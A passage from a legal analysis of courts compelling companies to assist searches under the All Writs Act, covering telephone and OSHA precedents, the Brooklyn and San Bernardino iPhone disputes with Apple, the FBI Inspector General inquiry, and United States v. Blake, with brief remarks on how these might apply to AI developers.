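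Orrick described the ruling as narrow. It depended largely on the "highly regulated, public nature of Mountain Bell", and he warned against reading it as permission for the "wholesale imposition" of search-warrant duties on private third parties. He also decided that a telephone company should have notice and a hearing before a judge orders it to help with electronic surveillance. The hearing can be private so that the suspects don't find out. The judge should consider how useful the surveillance is likely to be, whether the government can get the information another way, how heavy the burden on the company would be, whether limits on the order would reduce the disruption, and whether the government can fully compensate the company. A company that is heard before the order is issued can propose limits that the government would have no reason to suggest, as Mountain Bell had done.

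### The employer that would not allow safety monitors

Plum Creek Lumber was more closely connected to the investigation than any telephone company, because it was the business the government was inspecting. In January 1978 an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited its plant in Columbia Falls, Montana, after an explosion injured two employees. He saw other apparent violations and received complaints from workers. OSHA wanted employees to wear small devices that measured noise and sampled the air, which contained formaldehyde fumes. Plum Creek told employees not to wear them, arguing that the devices could distract them or catch in machinery. OSHA obtained a warrant, but most of the employees it asked refused. Only three wore the devices, and the results were inconclusive.

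The government then asked for an order under the Act making the company drop its policy. In *Plum Creek Lumber Co. v. Hutton* (1978), Judge Russell Smith of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana found that the devices were valuable and that a reasonable employer would allow them. He still refused the order, because no law required Plum Creek to accept even a minimal risk. He wrote that his agreement with the inspectors "adds neither to OSHA's power nor to the court's".

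The Ninth Circuit's *Plum Creek Lumber Company v. Hutton* (1979) affirmed the district judge's decision. Judge John Kilkenny wrote that the Act lets a court order a third party to give "nonburdensome technical assistance to law enforcement officers" in support of a valid warrant, but does not give the court "a roving commission" to make a business under investigation accept additional risks. Plum Creek did not use such devices itself, and it would have to pay for any accident. OSHA could also have put fixed samplers near the machines or had its own staff wear the devices and follow the workers. The government complained that inspections would take five times as long without the workers' help, but Kilkenny held that the Act does not oblige a company to make an investigation more efficient "when other forms are available".

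Although the government lost, it relied on Kilkenny's sentence about "nonburdensome" help in its 2016 application against Apple.

Some other judges were not persuaded that the risk mattered. The Seventh Circuit's *In the Matter of Establishment Inspection of Metro-East Manufacturing Company* (1981) followed Plum Creek in a dispute over two foundries, but called the question "debatable" and relied heavily on OSHA's failure to mention the devices in its regulations. It noted that two district courts had ruled the other way. In one of those cases, a witness who had fitted about 1,500 devices knew of no accidents. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the foundry case, thought a worker would be safer wearing a sampler than with an official hovering nearby.

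The added danger seems too slight to explain the result by itself. Kilkenny also can't have meant that a court always needs a statute imposing the particular duty, because under that rule New York Telephone would have won in 1977. OSHA's alternatives explain the result better, since the agency could do its inspection without Plum Creek's cooperation, only more slowly. White had said that a writ can be proper even when it is not strictly necessary, but he was considering surveillance that would have failed without the company's help.

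The three decisions let a court make a company use a capability it already has, even if its staff must do all the work, so long as the order is limited, the government pays and customers keep their service. They do not let a court make a company disconnect a customer so that agents can listen, or take on new risks to save investigators time. The rule about disconnecting customers comes from the wiretap statute, so a judge applying the Act would have to base it on the ban on unreasonable burdens. None of the three decisions settles whether the Act allows a court to order a company to disable a service when that is the only way to carry out a warrant. Mountain Bell supports the government on that question, because the company's help was indispensable, and the car case supports the company.

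When the U.S. government took Apple to court over the San Bernardino iPhone, its *Motion to Compel* (2016) cited Mountain Bell, while the ACLU, a civil liberties group supporting Apple, cited Plum Creek and the car case.

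## The Brooklyn iPhone case: a court refuses the order

On February 16, 2016, a federal court in California ordered Apple to write new software so that the FBI could get into the San Bernardino iPhone. Thirteen days later James Orenstein, the Brooklyn magistrate judge, refused to order Apple to get past the lock on another iPhone. This was a much easier task, which Apple already knew how to do, and it had given the government this kind of help at least 70 times. Orenstein (2016) held in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, 149 F. Supp. 3d 341, that a court cannot use the Act to give the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. He also found that all of the New York Telephone factors favored Apple.

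### A locked phone in a drug case

In June 2014 federal drug agents searched the home of Jun Feng in Queens, New York, in a methamphetamine investigation and took his iPhone 5s. They apparently left the phone alone until July 2015, when they got a warrant to search it. The phone was locked with a passcode that neither they nor the FBI could get past. It ran iOS 7, and Apple said it could bypass the lock on that version but not on iOS 8 or later. As it usually did, Apple told the agents it would unlock the phone if a court ordered it to, and gave them suitable wording for the order.

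The government applied for the order on October 8, 2015. Orenstein asked Apple to comment before he ruled, but only on whether the work was feasible and how burdensome it would be, so Apple's first reply covered only those questions. He then asked Apple to address whether the Act allowed the order at all, so the legal dispute began largely with him.

Feng pleaded guilty three days after the hearing. The government still sought the order, saying the phone might identify his customers and suppliers, and Orenstein agreed that the dispute was therefore not moot. In February Apple told Orenstein about nine other requests since October, covering twelve devices. It had objected in every case where it had received an order. With the San Bernardino order and one other, that made twelve pending cases, including Feng's.

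### A power that Congress had not granted

Orenstein found that the application met two of the Act's three requirements. He found Justice Stevens's 1977 distinction between helping a court and helping the police persuasive, but he had to follow the majority. Under the majority's reasoning, an order to help carry out a valid warrant is in aid of the court's jurisdiction. He also accepted that the order was "necessary or appropriate". The remaining requirement was that a writ be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

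The government thought this requirement was easy to satisfy. In *The Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2015), the U.S. Department of Justice relied on Justice White's statement that courts may use such writs "unless appropriately confined by Congress". It read this to mean that a court keeps its power unless Congress has expressly prohibited the order or passed statutes so comprehensive that a judge can infer a prohibition.

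Orenstein answered that White had been explaining the words "necessary or appropriate". If White's statement also settled what was "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", that second phrase would add nothing to the first. Congress could have left out "usages and principles" and simply required orders to be agreeable to the law. Orenstein therefore read the second phrase as requiring an order to fit with how the surrounding laws had developed and how courts had applied them.

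He tested the government's reading with two hypotheticals. In the first, the president asks Congress to authorize unlocking orders, and every member votes no because of privacy concerns. On the government's reading, a court could still issue the order, because Congress would have rejected the power without prohibiting it. In the second, Congress repeals a duty to assist the police because it is ruining the companies that must perform it. Courts could then impose the same duty under the Act. Congress might not even be able to prevent this, since a president with enough supporters in Congress to sustain a veto could block a ban.

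Orenstein thought such a reading would let judges give the executive branch powers that the legislature had withheld, and he doubted that it would be constitutional. Seventeen members of the Congress that passed the original Act had been delegates to the Constitutional Convention, and he found it implausible that they had meant to undermine the separation of powers they had helped create. He gave no opinion on whether the government should be able to make Apple unlock phones. He thought legislators should debate that question, and that a judge should not claim the founders had settled it in 1789.

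These are good arguments against the broadest version of the government's reading. In the telephone case, White himself argued that the order was consistent with what Congress had done, as well as relying on the absence of a prohibition. In 2017 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order to unlock an iPad, but it also held that a court cannot always fill a gap just because no statute covers the matter.

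### What did Congress reject?

Congress had not held a vote like the unanimous one in Orenstein's example, though its committees had held hearings. The FBI briefed Congress in 2009 about its difficulties with new technology and helped draft legislation that would have extended CALEA, the 1994 wiretap-assistance statute, to companies such as Apple. On the day the government applied for the order against Apple, the FBI's director, James Comey, told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation for the time being. Orenstein thought the government had deliberately chosen to get the power from judges, in proceedings that had until then been secret, rather than risk an open debate.

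The record also included three bills from 2015, which Congress had not passed either, that would have stopped the government from forcing a company to give this kind of help. Congress's failure to pass them should count in favor of the order if its failure to grant the power counts against it. Orenstein agreed with an earlier decision that "several equally tenable inferences" can follow from congressional inaction, but he thought that proposals and hearings gave a judge more evidence than silence. They do, but in this case they mostly show that Congress had not decided the question.

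Luo considers that reason enough to refuse. She argues that a court may fill a gap that Congress left by oversight, but has no jurisdiction to fill one that exists because legislators could not agree. Under this rule, a judge does not have to guess what Congress wanted. But almost any dispute about a new technology produces a few bills that never pass, so a handful of legislators could take a power away from the courts by starting a debate they had no prospect of winning.

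The Eleventh Circuit's method seems better. That court looked at laws Congress had passed on similar subjects and considered whether the order was consistent with them. A judge can do that without treating every stalled bill as a decision by Congress, and can still refuse an order when Congress has voted against granting the power.

Apple later defended the ruling on a stricter ground. In its brief to the district judge reviewing the case, Apple (2016) argued that the Act covers only the kinds of writ that courts used at the founding, and that courts could adapt those writs but not invent new ones. This argument is hard to reconcile with the telephone case, where the majority upheld the order despite Stevens's objection that it had no good common-law precedent.

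### CALEA and its exemptions

Orenstein also thought that Apple should win even if the government's reading was correct, because of CALEA. Congress passed that statute because it feared that digital and wireless telephones would defeat wiretaps. It requires telecommunications carriers, essentially telephone companies, to ensure that their networks can deliver intercepted calls, and information about who called whom, to officials who have a court order.

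Congress limited this duty in several ways so that it would not hold back new technology. CALEA does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a specific design or to prohibit a manufacturer or communications provider from adopting a feature. Its duties do not apply to "information services". That category includes electronic publishing, electronic messaging and services for storing and retrieving information, and it may also matter to chatbot developers. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. This encryption exemption seems to give Apple little help here, since Apple had supplied the lock and could bypass it.

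Apple relied mainly on the exemption for information services. It pointed out that iTunes lets customers store and retrieve music and that iMessage carries their messages. It argued that Congress had decided in CALEA which companies must assist the police and had left Apple out.

The Department of Justice replied that CALEA did not apply. It argued that the statute covers communications on their way from one person to another, while the agents wanted data already stored on a phone. It also argued that CALEA governs what a company must be able to do, and the government was asking Apple only to use an ability it already had. The department quoted a 1994 House committee report stating that the owners of information services "must cooperate when presented with a wiretap order". On this reading, Congress had excused these companies from preparing for surveillance but not from helping with it.

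Orenstein accepted much of this as a description of CALEA alone, but he read it together with other statutes. Congress had required service providers to preserve stored records when the government asks, and had required private parties to help with wiretaps and pen registers. It had imposed no similar duty for ordinary search warrants. Because Congress had covered the subject so thoroughly, he inferred that it meant to leave companies like Apple free of that duty, though he admitted that this was "a close call".

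The Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar argument, made by the defendants rather than Apple, in the iPad case. The judges explained that CALEA's requirements are about "design choices". The exemption would matter if a court had ordered Apple to design its devices so that the police could get into them later, but Apple had already designed and sold the iPad.

That reading is more convincing. Even if a company doesn't have to build a tool, it isn't obviously free to withhold one it already has, and the clause about product design limits only what CALEA itself authorizes. Orenstein's inference from the absence of a statutory duty is also hard to reconcile with the telephone case, in which no statute required help with pen registers and White upheld the order anyway. But the same reading gives a company a good argument against an order to redesign its product, because Congress did make a choice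 about product design.

### Closeness: whose property was it?

Orenstein went on to explain that he would have refused the order as a matter of discretion even if the Act had allowed it.

Orenstein began with Apple's connection to the crime. The gamblers in 1976 were using the telephone company's lines, but Feng owned his phone. The government pointed out that Feng had only licensed the software on it. Orenstein replied that the license forbade Feng to sell or redistribute the software, and that Feng had sold methamphetamine, not software. He added that so many products now contain licensed software that, on the government's theory, nearly every manufacturer would be closely connected to its customers' crimes.

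The government also argued that Apple's software was thwarting the search. Orenstein answered that Apple was declining to help, whereas the telephone company had kept agents away from facilities it controlled. This answer is less persuasive, because White had written that the Act covers people who take no active step to get in the way.

Finally, the government argued that "minimum contacts" were enough, a much lower standard that it borrowed from a 1990 appeals court decision about the Teamsters union. Orenstein explained that the phrase concerned whether a court had authority over people outside its state. Nobody disputed that he had authority over Apple, and the question was whether the company was too remote from Feng's crimes.

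The Eleventh Circuit came to the opposite conclusion about the iPad. Apple owned the iPad's operating system, and Apple's servers carried the messages sent from the device and backed up its data. The government had made a similar point about Feng's phone, which someone had tried to erase using Apple's remote-wipe service. Orenstein's argument about ownership gives much less protection to a company whose servers the suspect was using than to one that sells a device and has little more to do with it.

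### Burden: reputation, conscience and the next request

Unlocking one working iPhone with an old operating system would not have cost Apple much, and the government argued that only the direct costs of compliance counted. Orenstein disagreed. White had mentioned that pen registers were not "offensive" to the telephone company, a remark that would have been pointless if only money mattered.

Apple sold its phones partly on their security, and it feared that defeating that security for the government would damage its customers' trust. The government dismissed this concern as "public relations". Orenstein thought a company that depends on the public could reasonably care about public relations, and he saw no evidence that Apple was insincere. He also thought a court should give weight to a company's decision about what kind of business it wants to be, even if the judge would have decided differently.

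The point about reputation has a weakness. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Apple's lawyer had acknowledged at the hearing that helping would not undermine customers' trust if the law gave a sufficient basis for requiring it. If so, helping would harm Apple's reputation only if the order was unlawful, or at least legally doubtful, which was the question the judge had to decide.

To find out whether the government saw any limit, Orenstein asked whether a court could make a drug company supply lethal-injection drugs if the company objected to capital punishment. The government called the question inflammatory. It later wrote that the answer "would depend upon the particular law, facts, and circumstances", and that Apple had raised no objection of conscience. Orenstein did not think the example was fanciful, because Justice Samuel Alito had asked in a 2015 Supreme Court argument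 whether judges should tolerate a "guerilla war against the death penalty" aimed at keeping the drugs from the states. A judge who shared that concern could easily decide that the company was obstructing a lawful execution.

The example exposes a problem, since the government could not name a principle that would protect the drug company. But it does not show that unlocking a phone is an unreasonable burden. A judge who weighs each case separately could refuse an order for the drugs and still grant one for the phone.

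Orenstein also argued that if each judge looked only at the request in front of him, none would consider the combined burden on Apple. The government had predicted that this burden would shrink as people replaced phones running older software. Orenstein pointed out that the government kept asking for help with newer phones too, which took more work. He added that once a few judges had found the burden trivial, a later judge might feel bound to do the same, however many requests had followed.

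This argument applies better to a large technology company than to New York Telephone. White knew that the telephone company would receive more orders and did not count them toward its burden, but each one was easy to obey. However, Orenstein did not say how many requests would make an easy task unreasonable. A company that has obeyed 70 orders has also shown that it can handle that many.

### Necessity and the government's own tools

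The government told Orenstein that examining the phone without Apple, if possible at all, would take "significant resources" and might harm the device. But in July 2015 prosecutors in the same district had told another judge that the Department of Homeland Security could override the passcode on the iPhone of a defendant, Adamou Djibo. They were defending their use of evidence from that phone by arguing that they would have obtained it anyway. Their expert testified that the unlocking tool was "finicky" but had worked on some Apple devices. Djibo's phone ran a later operating system than Feng's, which both sides considered harder to bypass.

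When Orenstein asked about this, the government gave a third account. It said that the tool, which tries one passcode after another, varied in its success from device to device and might trigger a feature that erases the phone. Orenstein asked why that risk had been acceptable with Djibo's phone but not with Feng's. Prosecutors had also declined to find out whether an intelligence agency could open the phone, arguing that the Act did not require them to ask. Orenstein concluded that the government's statements were all unreliable because they conflicted, and that it had not met its burden of proving that it needed Apple's help.

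The third account was plausible, since a tool can work on one phone and endanger the data on another. Orenstein found only that the government had failed to prove it needed help to open Feng's phone, not that it could open the phone by itself. Another judge could demand the same proof without sharing his view of Congress.

### How the case ended

On March 7, 2016, the government took the matter to a district judge. Techdirt's *DOJ To NY Court* (2016) quotes a passage arguing that the government could not bypass the lock "without risking data destruction" but that "Apple can." The case went to Judge Margo Brodie a week later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

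The two sides disagreed about how much weight the district judge should give Orenstein's decision. The government called its filing a renewed application, which she could decide afresh. Apple noted that the government had labeled the same filing an appeal on the court's docket, and argued that she could reverse only if the decision was "clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The choice of standard mattered mainly for factual findings, such as the one on necessity, because she could correct a legal mistake under either standard.

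Meanwhile the government dropped its demand in the San Bernardino case, because someone else had found a way into that phone. On April 8 it told Brodie that it would not change its application about Feng's phone. A week later Apple complained that the government had not shown that it had tried the new method or made a serious attempt to get the passcode from Feng.

On the evening of April 21, someone gave the government the passcode. The U.S. Department of Justice's letter *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc* (2016) identified the person only as "an individual" and said that the government had entered the passcode by hand and unlocked the phone. JURIST's *DOJ drops case attempting to force Apple to unlock iPhone* (2016) reported that, according to people close to the matter, the person was Feng, who had earlier told investigators that he could not remember the passcode. The government withdrew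 its application on April 22. A Justice Department spokeswoman, quoted by the Lincoln Daily News, said that the cases had "never been about setting a court precedent". This was the second phone within a month that the government had opened without Apple's help, after telling courts that it needed that help.

Brodie therefore never ruled, and no higher court reviewed Orenstein's reasoning. He had acknowledged that a decision like his is "plainly not controlling in other cases", though other judges may find it persuasive. The Eleventh Circuit's decision has more authority, because federal trial judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia must follow it. But Apple had not objected to the iPad order, and the appeals court relied partly on that in finding the burden reasonable. Even in those states, a company that does object could argue that its case is different. Judges elsewhere are free to prefer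 Orenstein's view.

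## The San Bernardino iPhone case: an order to write new software

Apple already had a method that would have unlocked Jun Feng's phone in Brooklyn, but it had none for the San Bernardino phone, which ran iOS 9. Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in California, therefore ordered the company to create one. The two sides argued for a month about whether the Act allowed the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before any judge ruled on that question. Altering an AI model would be more like creating that unlocking method than like leasing a telephone line or tracing a call.

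### What Apple had to build

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino and died in a shootout with police later that day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the FBI found an iPhone 5c in Farook's car. It belonged to his employer, the county health department, which agreed to the search. The FBI had copies of some of the phone's data from Apple's iCloud servers, but the latest was from October 19, about six weeks before the attack.

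Farook had locked the phone with a numeric passcode. The FBI could not simply try every combination, because ten wrong guesses might permanently destroy the key to the data. The phone's software also imposed delays between guesses.

On February 16, 2016, the government applied ex parte for Apple's help, and Pym signed the order the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required "reasonable technical assistance" that would do three things:

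- bypass or disable the auto-erase function, whether or not Farook had turned it on
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection
- remove any delay between guesses that the software added to the delay caused by the hardware.

The FBI would guess the passcode itself. The order suggested that Apple supply a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave its operating system and stored data unchanged. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone at its own facility and give the FBI remote access, or use a different method if the government agreed. Apple had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

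Apple had to sign the file because an iPhone runs system software only if the software carries an electronic signature that only Apple can produce. Without that signature, the phone would have rejected any system software the FBI wrote. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, explained in a declaration filed with Hanna (2016), *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna*, that other companies use similar checks to detect tampering and that federal guidelines recommend them.

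### The New York Telephone factors

The government argued that Apple was close to the matter because it had designed and sold the phone, and wrote and still owned the software blocking the search. In its March 10 brief, the U.S. government (2016) wrote that Apple had established "suzerainty over its users' phones" by controlling which software could run on them. It thought Apple was closer to the matter than New York Telephone had been, because the telephone company had not set up its lines to keep agents out.

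Apple (2016) replied five days later that it did not own or possess the phone, and that the crime was over. It argued that companies in the earlier cases had given minimal help with a crime that was still going on. One was a bank whose customer's credit card might have been supporting a fugitive. Apple also argued that if a software license or regular updates were enough, a manufacturer would stay connected to each customer's phone forever.

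Apple has the better argument on this factor. The government could call Apple close to the controversy only by defining the controversy as the government's "inability to search Farook's iPhone". Under that definition, any company able to remove an obstacle is close to the case, so the factor excludes almost nobody. In 1977 Justice White relied on the gamblers' continuing use of the telephone company's lines, which connected the company to the suspected crime as well as to the search.

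Apple's motion, quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016), relied on a sworn estimate by Neuenschwander that the software would probably take up much of the time of six to ten engineers and other employees for two to four weeks. He added that this was hard to estimate because nobody had done it before. The government accepted the figures, called the burden modest for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay Apple's reasonable costs.

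Apple objected mainly to the kind of work and its consequences. It had never built a tool to defeat its own security. It considered the idea dangerous and called it "offensive", a word from White's opinion. The government replied that Apple did not find writing software offensive in general, and that the company was protecting a marketing strategy. It quoted Apple's website, which had told customers "Apple cannot bypass your passcode". Apple answered that none of its 627 American advertisements since October 2014 had promoted its ability to block police requests.

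The government argued that Apple's help was necessary because only Apple could sign software so that the phone would accept it, and Apple's engineers had agreed that they knew of no other workable method. Apple blamed the FBI for closing off one alternative. After the attack, the county had reset the password to Farook's iCloud account at the FBI's direction, so the phone could no longer send a new backup to Apple's servers. The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that this was a mistake. The government maintained that a backup would have failed anyway, because agents had found the phone switched off, and an iPhone that has been off does not back itself up until someone enters the passcode.

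Apple also complained that the FBI had not shown it had asked other agencies, such as the National Security Agency, for help. The government replied that in 1977 the Supreme Court had considered only what the FBI could do, and had not required the bureau to consult the whole federal government.

### Creating a product or using an existing capability

Apple's most important argument was that a court should not treat creating a product like using a capability the company already has. Many courts had ordered Apple to unlock phones. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (2014), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, directed Apple to help agents reach unencrypted data on an iPhone, for example. Apple could obey orders like that with its existing methods. Pym's order would have required it to design, write and test a new operating system, which Apple called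 "GovtOS".

The government answered that courts had compelled programming before, in the Mountain Bell case and in a similar 1979 appeals court decision. Apple pointed out that the programming in the 1979 case took less than a minute, and that the telephone companies already traced calls for their own purposes. The government suggested in a footnote that developing the tracing programs must have taken much longer. That is surely true, but it helps Apple, because the companies had done that work before any court ordered them to help.

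A 2006 civil case involving Google gave the government better support. A federal court in California held that payment could make up for the burden of writing new code to extract search records, which would take up to eight working days. Apple replied that civil subpoenas follow different rules and that Google was retrieving data from its existing systems. The need for new code therefore cannot settle the matter by itself. Writing a short program to collect records is closer to ordinary compliance than rebuilding a product to disable its security.

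The government also argued that writing software could not be an unreasonable burden for a company that does it every day. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer ordered to retrain a model. But in New York Telephone, White had considered whether the telephone company itself used pen registers, rather than whether its technicians could install them. Apple regularly wrote operating systems, but it had never written one to bypass its own security features.

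Apple's distinction also has a weakness. In another footnote, the government offered an alternative that would take less of Apple's labor, in which the company would hand over its source code and private signing key and the FBI would write the software. The government cited a 2014 appeals court decision upholding sanctions against a company that had failed to comply with an order to produce, among other things, an encryption key. Apple's code and key already existed, so Apple could have delivered them without creating anything new. But the government itself called them "the keys to the kingdom" elsewhere in the brief, and they were far more dangerous than the tool Pym had ordered.

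A rule against forcing a company to create something would therefore not protect its most sensitive possessions. Nor would it protect model weights, since they already exist and the developer can copy them. To protect them, a judge would have to consider how much damage the item demanded could do, as well as whether the company would have to create it.

### One phone or many

The government insisted that the order covered one phone and that later cases would depend on their own facts. Apple had written in its motion, "This is not a case about one isolated iPhone" (quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order*, 2016). FBI Director James Comey helped Apple's argument when he told Congress that he would "of course" go back to court for help with other devices.

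The two sides disagreed about whether a judge could take those future demands into account. Apple noted that in Mountain Bell the Ninth Circuit had considered the risk of a malfunction together with the risk from other court-ordered traces. The U.S. government answered that White had counted only the cost of the order before him, and that a court could compensate Apple for each later order. Apple had answered 27,000 requests about devices in the first half of 2015, providing data about 60 percent of the time.

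That last figure is not very relevant, because sending records to the police is a different job from weakening a phone's security. However, the government's reading of the telephone case is fair if cost is the only concern. Later orders would have cost Apple less. Neuenschwander said that once the software existed, Apple could probably adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes.

Neither brief directly addressed how obeying the first order would affect later ones. Apple would already have had the software, so it could no longer have told the next judge that the government was asking for something new, and the burden of the second order would have looked trivial. A judge who ignores later requests when deciding the first one therefore misses much of that order's effect, because it removes the company's best objection to the rest.

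### Could the tool escape?

Apple also warned that criminals or foreign agents might steal the software. The government thought this implausible for several reasons. Apple could keep the software on its own premises, and a thief would still need the phone itself. The software would contain the identifier of Farook's phone, and changing that identifier would invalidate Apple's signature, so the altered software would not run on another phone. Apple already protected its source code and signing key, and the government saw no reason it couldn't protect this software too.

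Neuenschwander disagreed with this description. Apple makes one operating system for all phones of a given model and adds the signature for a particular phone during installation. GovtOS would therefore work in principle on every iPhone of the same model, and Apple would restrict it to Farook's phone only at the end. In the passages Apple quoted, he warned that "a malicious actor with sufficient access" could prepare it for another phone as easily as Apple could.

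Both accounts can be correct. A thief who stole only the finished file for Farook's phone would gain very little. The danger was that someone would obtain the general version and also find a way to get Apple's signature on it. Anyone who could get that signature would already be a serious threat to iPhone users, but GovtOS would save them from having to write the software. The risk would also grow as more employees handled the tool and more courts demanded it. Susan Landau, a security expert, told Congress that making the process routine would make it "too easy for a sophisticated enemy".

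A theft would mostly harm Apple's customers, and it is uncertain whether that harm counts as a burden on Apple. The government argued that Apple had cited no case treating such a harm as a burden under the Act. Apple relied on the danger to workers in the Plum Creek case, but the company in that case would have paid for any accidents.

The parties had a similar dispute about foreign governments, which Apple feared would demand the same software once it existed. The government blamed any such pressure on Apple's decision to do business abroad, and pointed out that Apple had supplied data in response to 74 percent of China's requests about iPhones in early 2015. In a declaration filed with Hanna, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, swore that the company used the same security everywhere and, as far as he knew, had never worked with any government to create a backdoor. Apple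 could answer requests for records without creating a backdoor, so the government's figure does not show that it had already given in to demands for one.

### Code as speech

Apple argued that the order would violate the First Amendment even if the Act allowed it. Courts have held that freedom of speech includes a right not to speak. Programmers can write many different programs for the same task because they choose the language, the structure and how to explain their code. Apple cited *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court wrote that "computer code conveying information is 'speech'". A federal trial court in California also held in *United States v. Elcom* (2002) that the First Amendment covers code.

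Apple combined these decisions with a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*. The Court said in that case that forcing people to say something they would not otherwise say changes the content of their speech, and it applied a very demanding test. Apple had publicly said that security should not come at the expense of privacy. It argued that the order would make it write code reflecting the government's opposite view and then endorse that code by signing it.

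The U.S. government relied on the same two decisions about code. The *Corley* court had added that code's "functional capability is not speech", and the *Elcom* court had warned against giving all programming the strongest protection. The government argued that in the cases Apple cited, the law had stopped programmers from sharing their work with the public, whereas nobody outside Apple would see GovtOS. It also argued that the order specified only what the software had to do, and that Apple could write whatever it liked in the code's comments.

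The government considered *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) the closest precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring law schools to accommodate military recruiters, even if the schools opposed the military's policies. The Court reasoned that the rule mainly regulated conduct and that any speech it required was incidental. The government argued that removing a phone's barriers was also conduct. It added that courts routinely make people say things they would rather not, for example by requiring witnesses to testify.

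Apple replied that hosting a recruiter is very different from creating something. It argued that under the government's theory, officials with a legitimate purpose could force an artist to paint a poster or an author to write a book.

The government's argument seems stronger for this order. Officials would want the poster because of what it told people, but GovtOS would have worked just as well if nobody read its code. The signature lets a phone verify that a file comes from Apple, and few people would take it as a statement of the company's opinions once they knew a court had required it. The precedents establish that code can be speech, but that doesn't mean every order to write code forces someone to express a message. An order about software that produces language might be harder to defend on this ground, and whether training a model is speech is a separate question.

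Apple's other constitutional argument was weaker. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. Apple argued that making its engineers work for weeks against the company's values would violate both their autonomy and the company's. It cited the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, which protects intimate personal choices and has little to do with a company's choice of products. The government answered that Apple was receiving plenty of legal process and that no precedent recognized a right not to develop source code.

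### The FBI finds another way in

Pym had scheduled a hearing for March 22. The day before, the government asked her to postpone it because an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone, according to Choi's (2017) case summary. On March 28 the government reported that it had accessed the phone's data and no longer needed Apple's help. Pym canceled her order the next day (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). She had issued the original order before hearing from Apple and never ruled on its objections, so the order is weak authority for compelling anyone to write software.

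The FBI eventually found that the phone held only information about work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018). The search may still have been reasonable, since investigators could not have known this in advance.

### What the Inspector General found

When the government applied for the order, it said that "the assistance sought can only be provided by Apple". The commentator Sanchez later compared this claim with what the FBI had actually done. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, worried that some of her colleagues had known of another method and kept quiet. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, investigated.

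The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) cleared the FBI of making false statements. The FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified to Congress or when prosecutors filed their first court papers. But the Inspector General found that the FBI's cryptographic unit, which was assigned to unlock the phone, had not tried every possible way in.

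The unit's chief had relied on a senior engineer who said he had checked with "everybody", but the chief did not find out whom that included. He had also wanted the engineer only to learn what the FBI's partners already had, not to ask outside vendors what they could develop.

Another FBI team, the Remote Operations Unit, worked with such vendors, mainly on national security matters. Its chief said that nobody had asked him for help and that he had understood there was a "line in the sand" against using classified tools in criminal cases. He began contacting vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before the government went to court. He knew that one vendor had completed almost 90 percent of a method for that type of phone before turning to other work. He said the vendor made the project a priority at his request. It offered a possible solution on March 16 and demonstrated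 it to FBI leaders four days later.

The FBI disputed part of this account, telling the Inspector General that there had been no delay and that the vendor had recently described developing the method on its own. The Inspector General found this inconsistent with the testimony of the unit chief who dealt with the vendor. Either way, the unit chief knew how far the vendor had got, and the Inspector General concluded that prosecutors should have known too before deciding whether to take legal action against Apple.

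Hess suspected that the chief of the cryptographic unit had wanted a ruling against Apple more than a way into the phone. The chief admitted being frustrated when the case could not go forward and asking his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the FBI as a whole had cared more about a precedent than about the phone (EFF). The evidence doesn't quite support that, because it points to only one official who may have had this motive. Meanwhile, Hess was telling a deputy to ask "everyone else," and another unit was looking for a vendor.

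The government's claim that it needed Apple's help was sincere but poorly researched, which is the more useful finding for later cases. The vendor finished in about a month, roughly the longest time Apple had estimated for building its own tool. A judge who had asked for a list of the people the FBI had consulted might have discovered the gap in its research before ordering anything. Courts could sensibly require such a list before ordering any company to build something, since the applicant usually knows much more about its own options than the company or the judge does.

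### The Eleventh Circuit's iPad decision

*United States v. Blake*, a 2017 Eleventh Circuit decision, involved the much simpler task of unlocking an iPad. Dontavious Blake and Tara Jo Moore ran a prostitution ring that included at least two girls under eighteen. Apple helped the FBI open an iPad from their townhouse, and a jury later convicted both of child sex trafficking. They argued on appeal that the district court had exceeded its power under the Act and should have excluded the evidence.

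The appeals court considered the order necessary because the FBI had no other way to carry out the search. In support, it cited its earlier ruling that forcing a suspect to produce password-protected data without sufficient immunity violates the Fifth Amendment. Its brief discussion of necessity does not mention the FBI's own technical options, which had proved so important in San Bernardino.

Apple had argued in its San Bernardino brief that this order was different because it used existing means of access. *Blake* is therefore good authority for making a company use a tool it already has, but it leaves open whether a court can make a company build one.

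The decision may also leave people with no effective way to challenge an order to unlock their data when the company complies without objecting. The judges pointed out that the limit on unreasonable burdens protects third parties like Apple, not criminal defendants. They called it a "thorny question" whether Blake and Moore could rely on Apple's rights, and did not answer it because the order was lawful anyway. They also left open whether a court should exclude the evidence if an order violated the Act.

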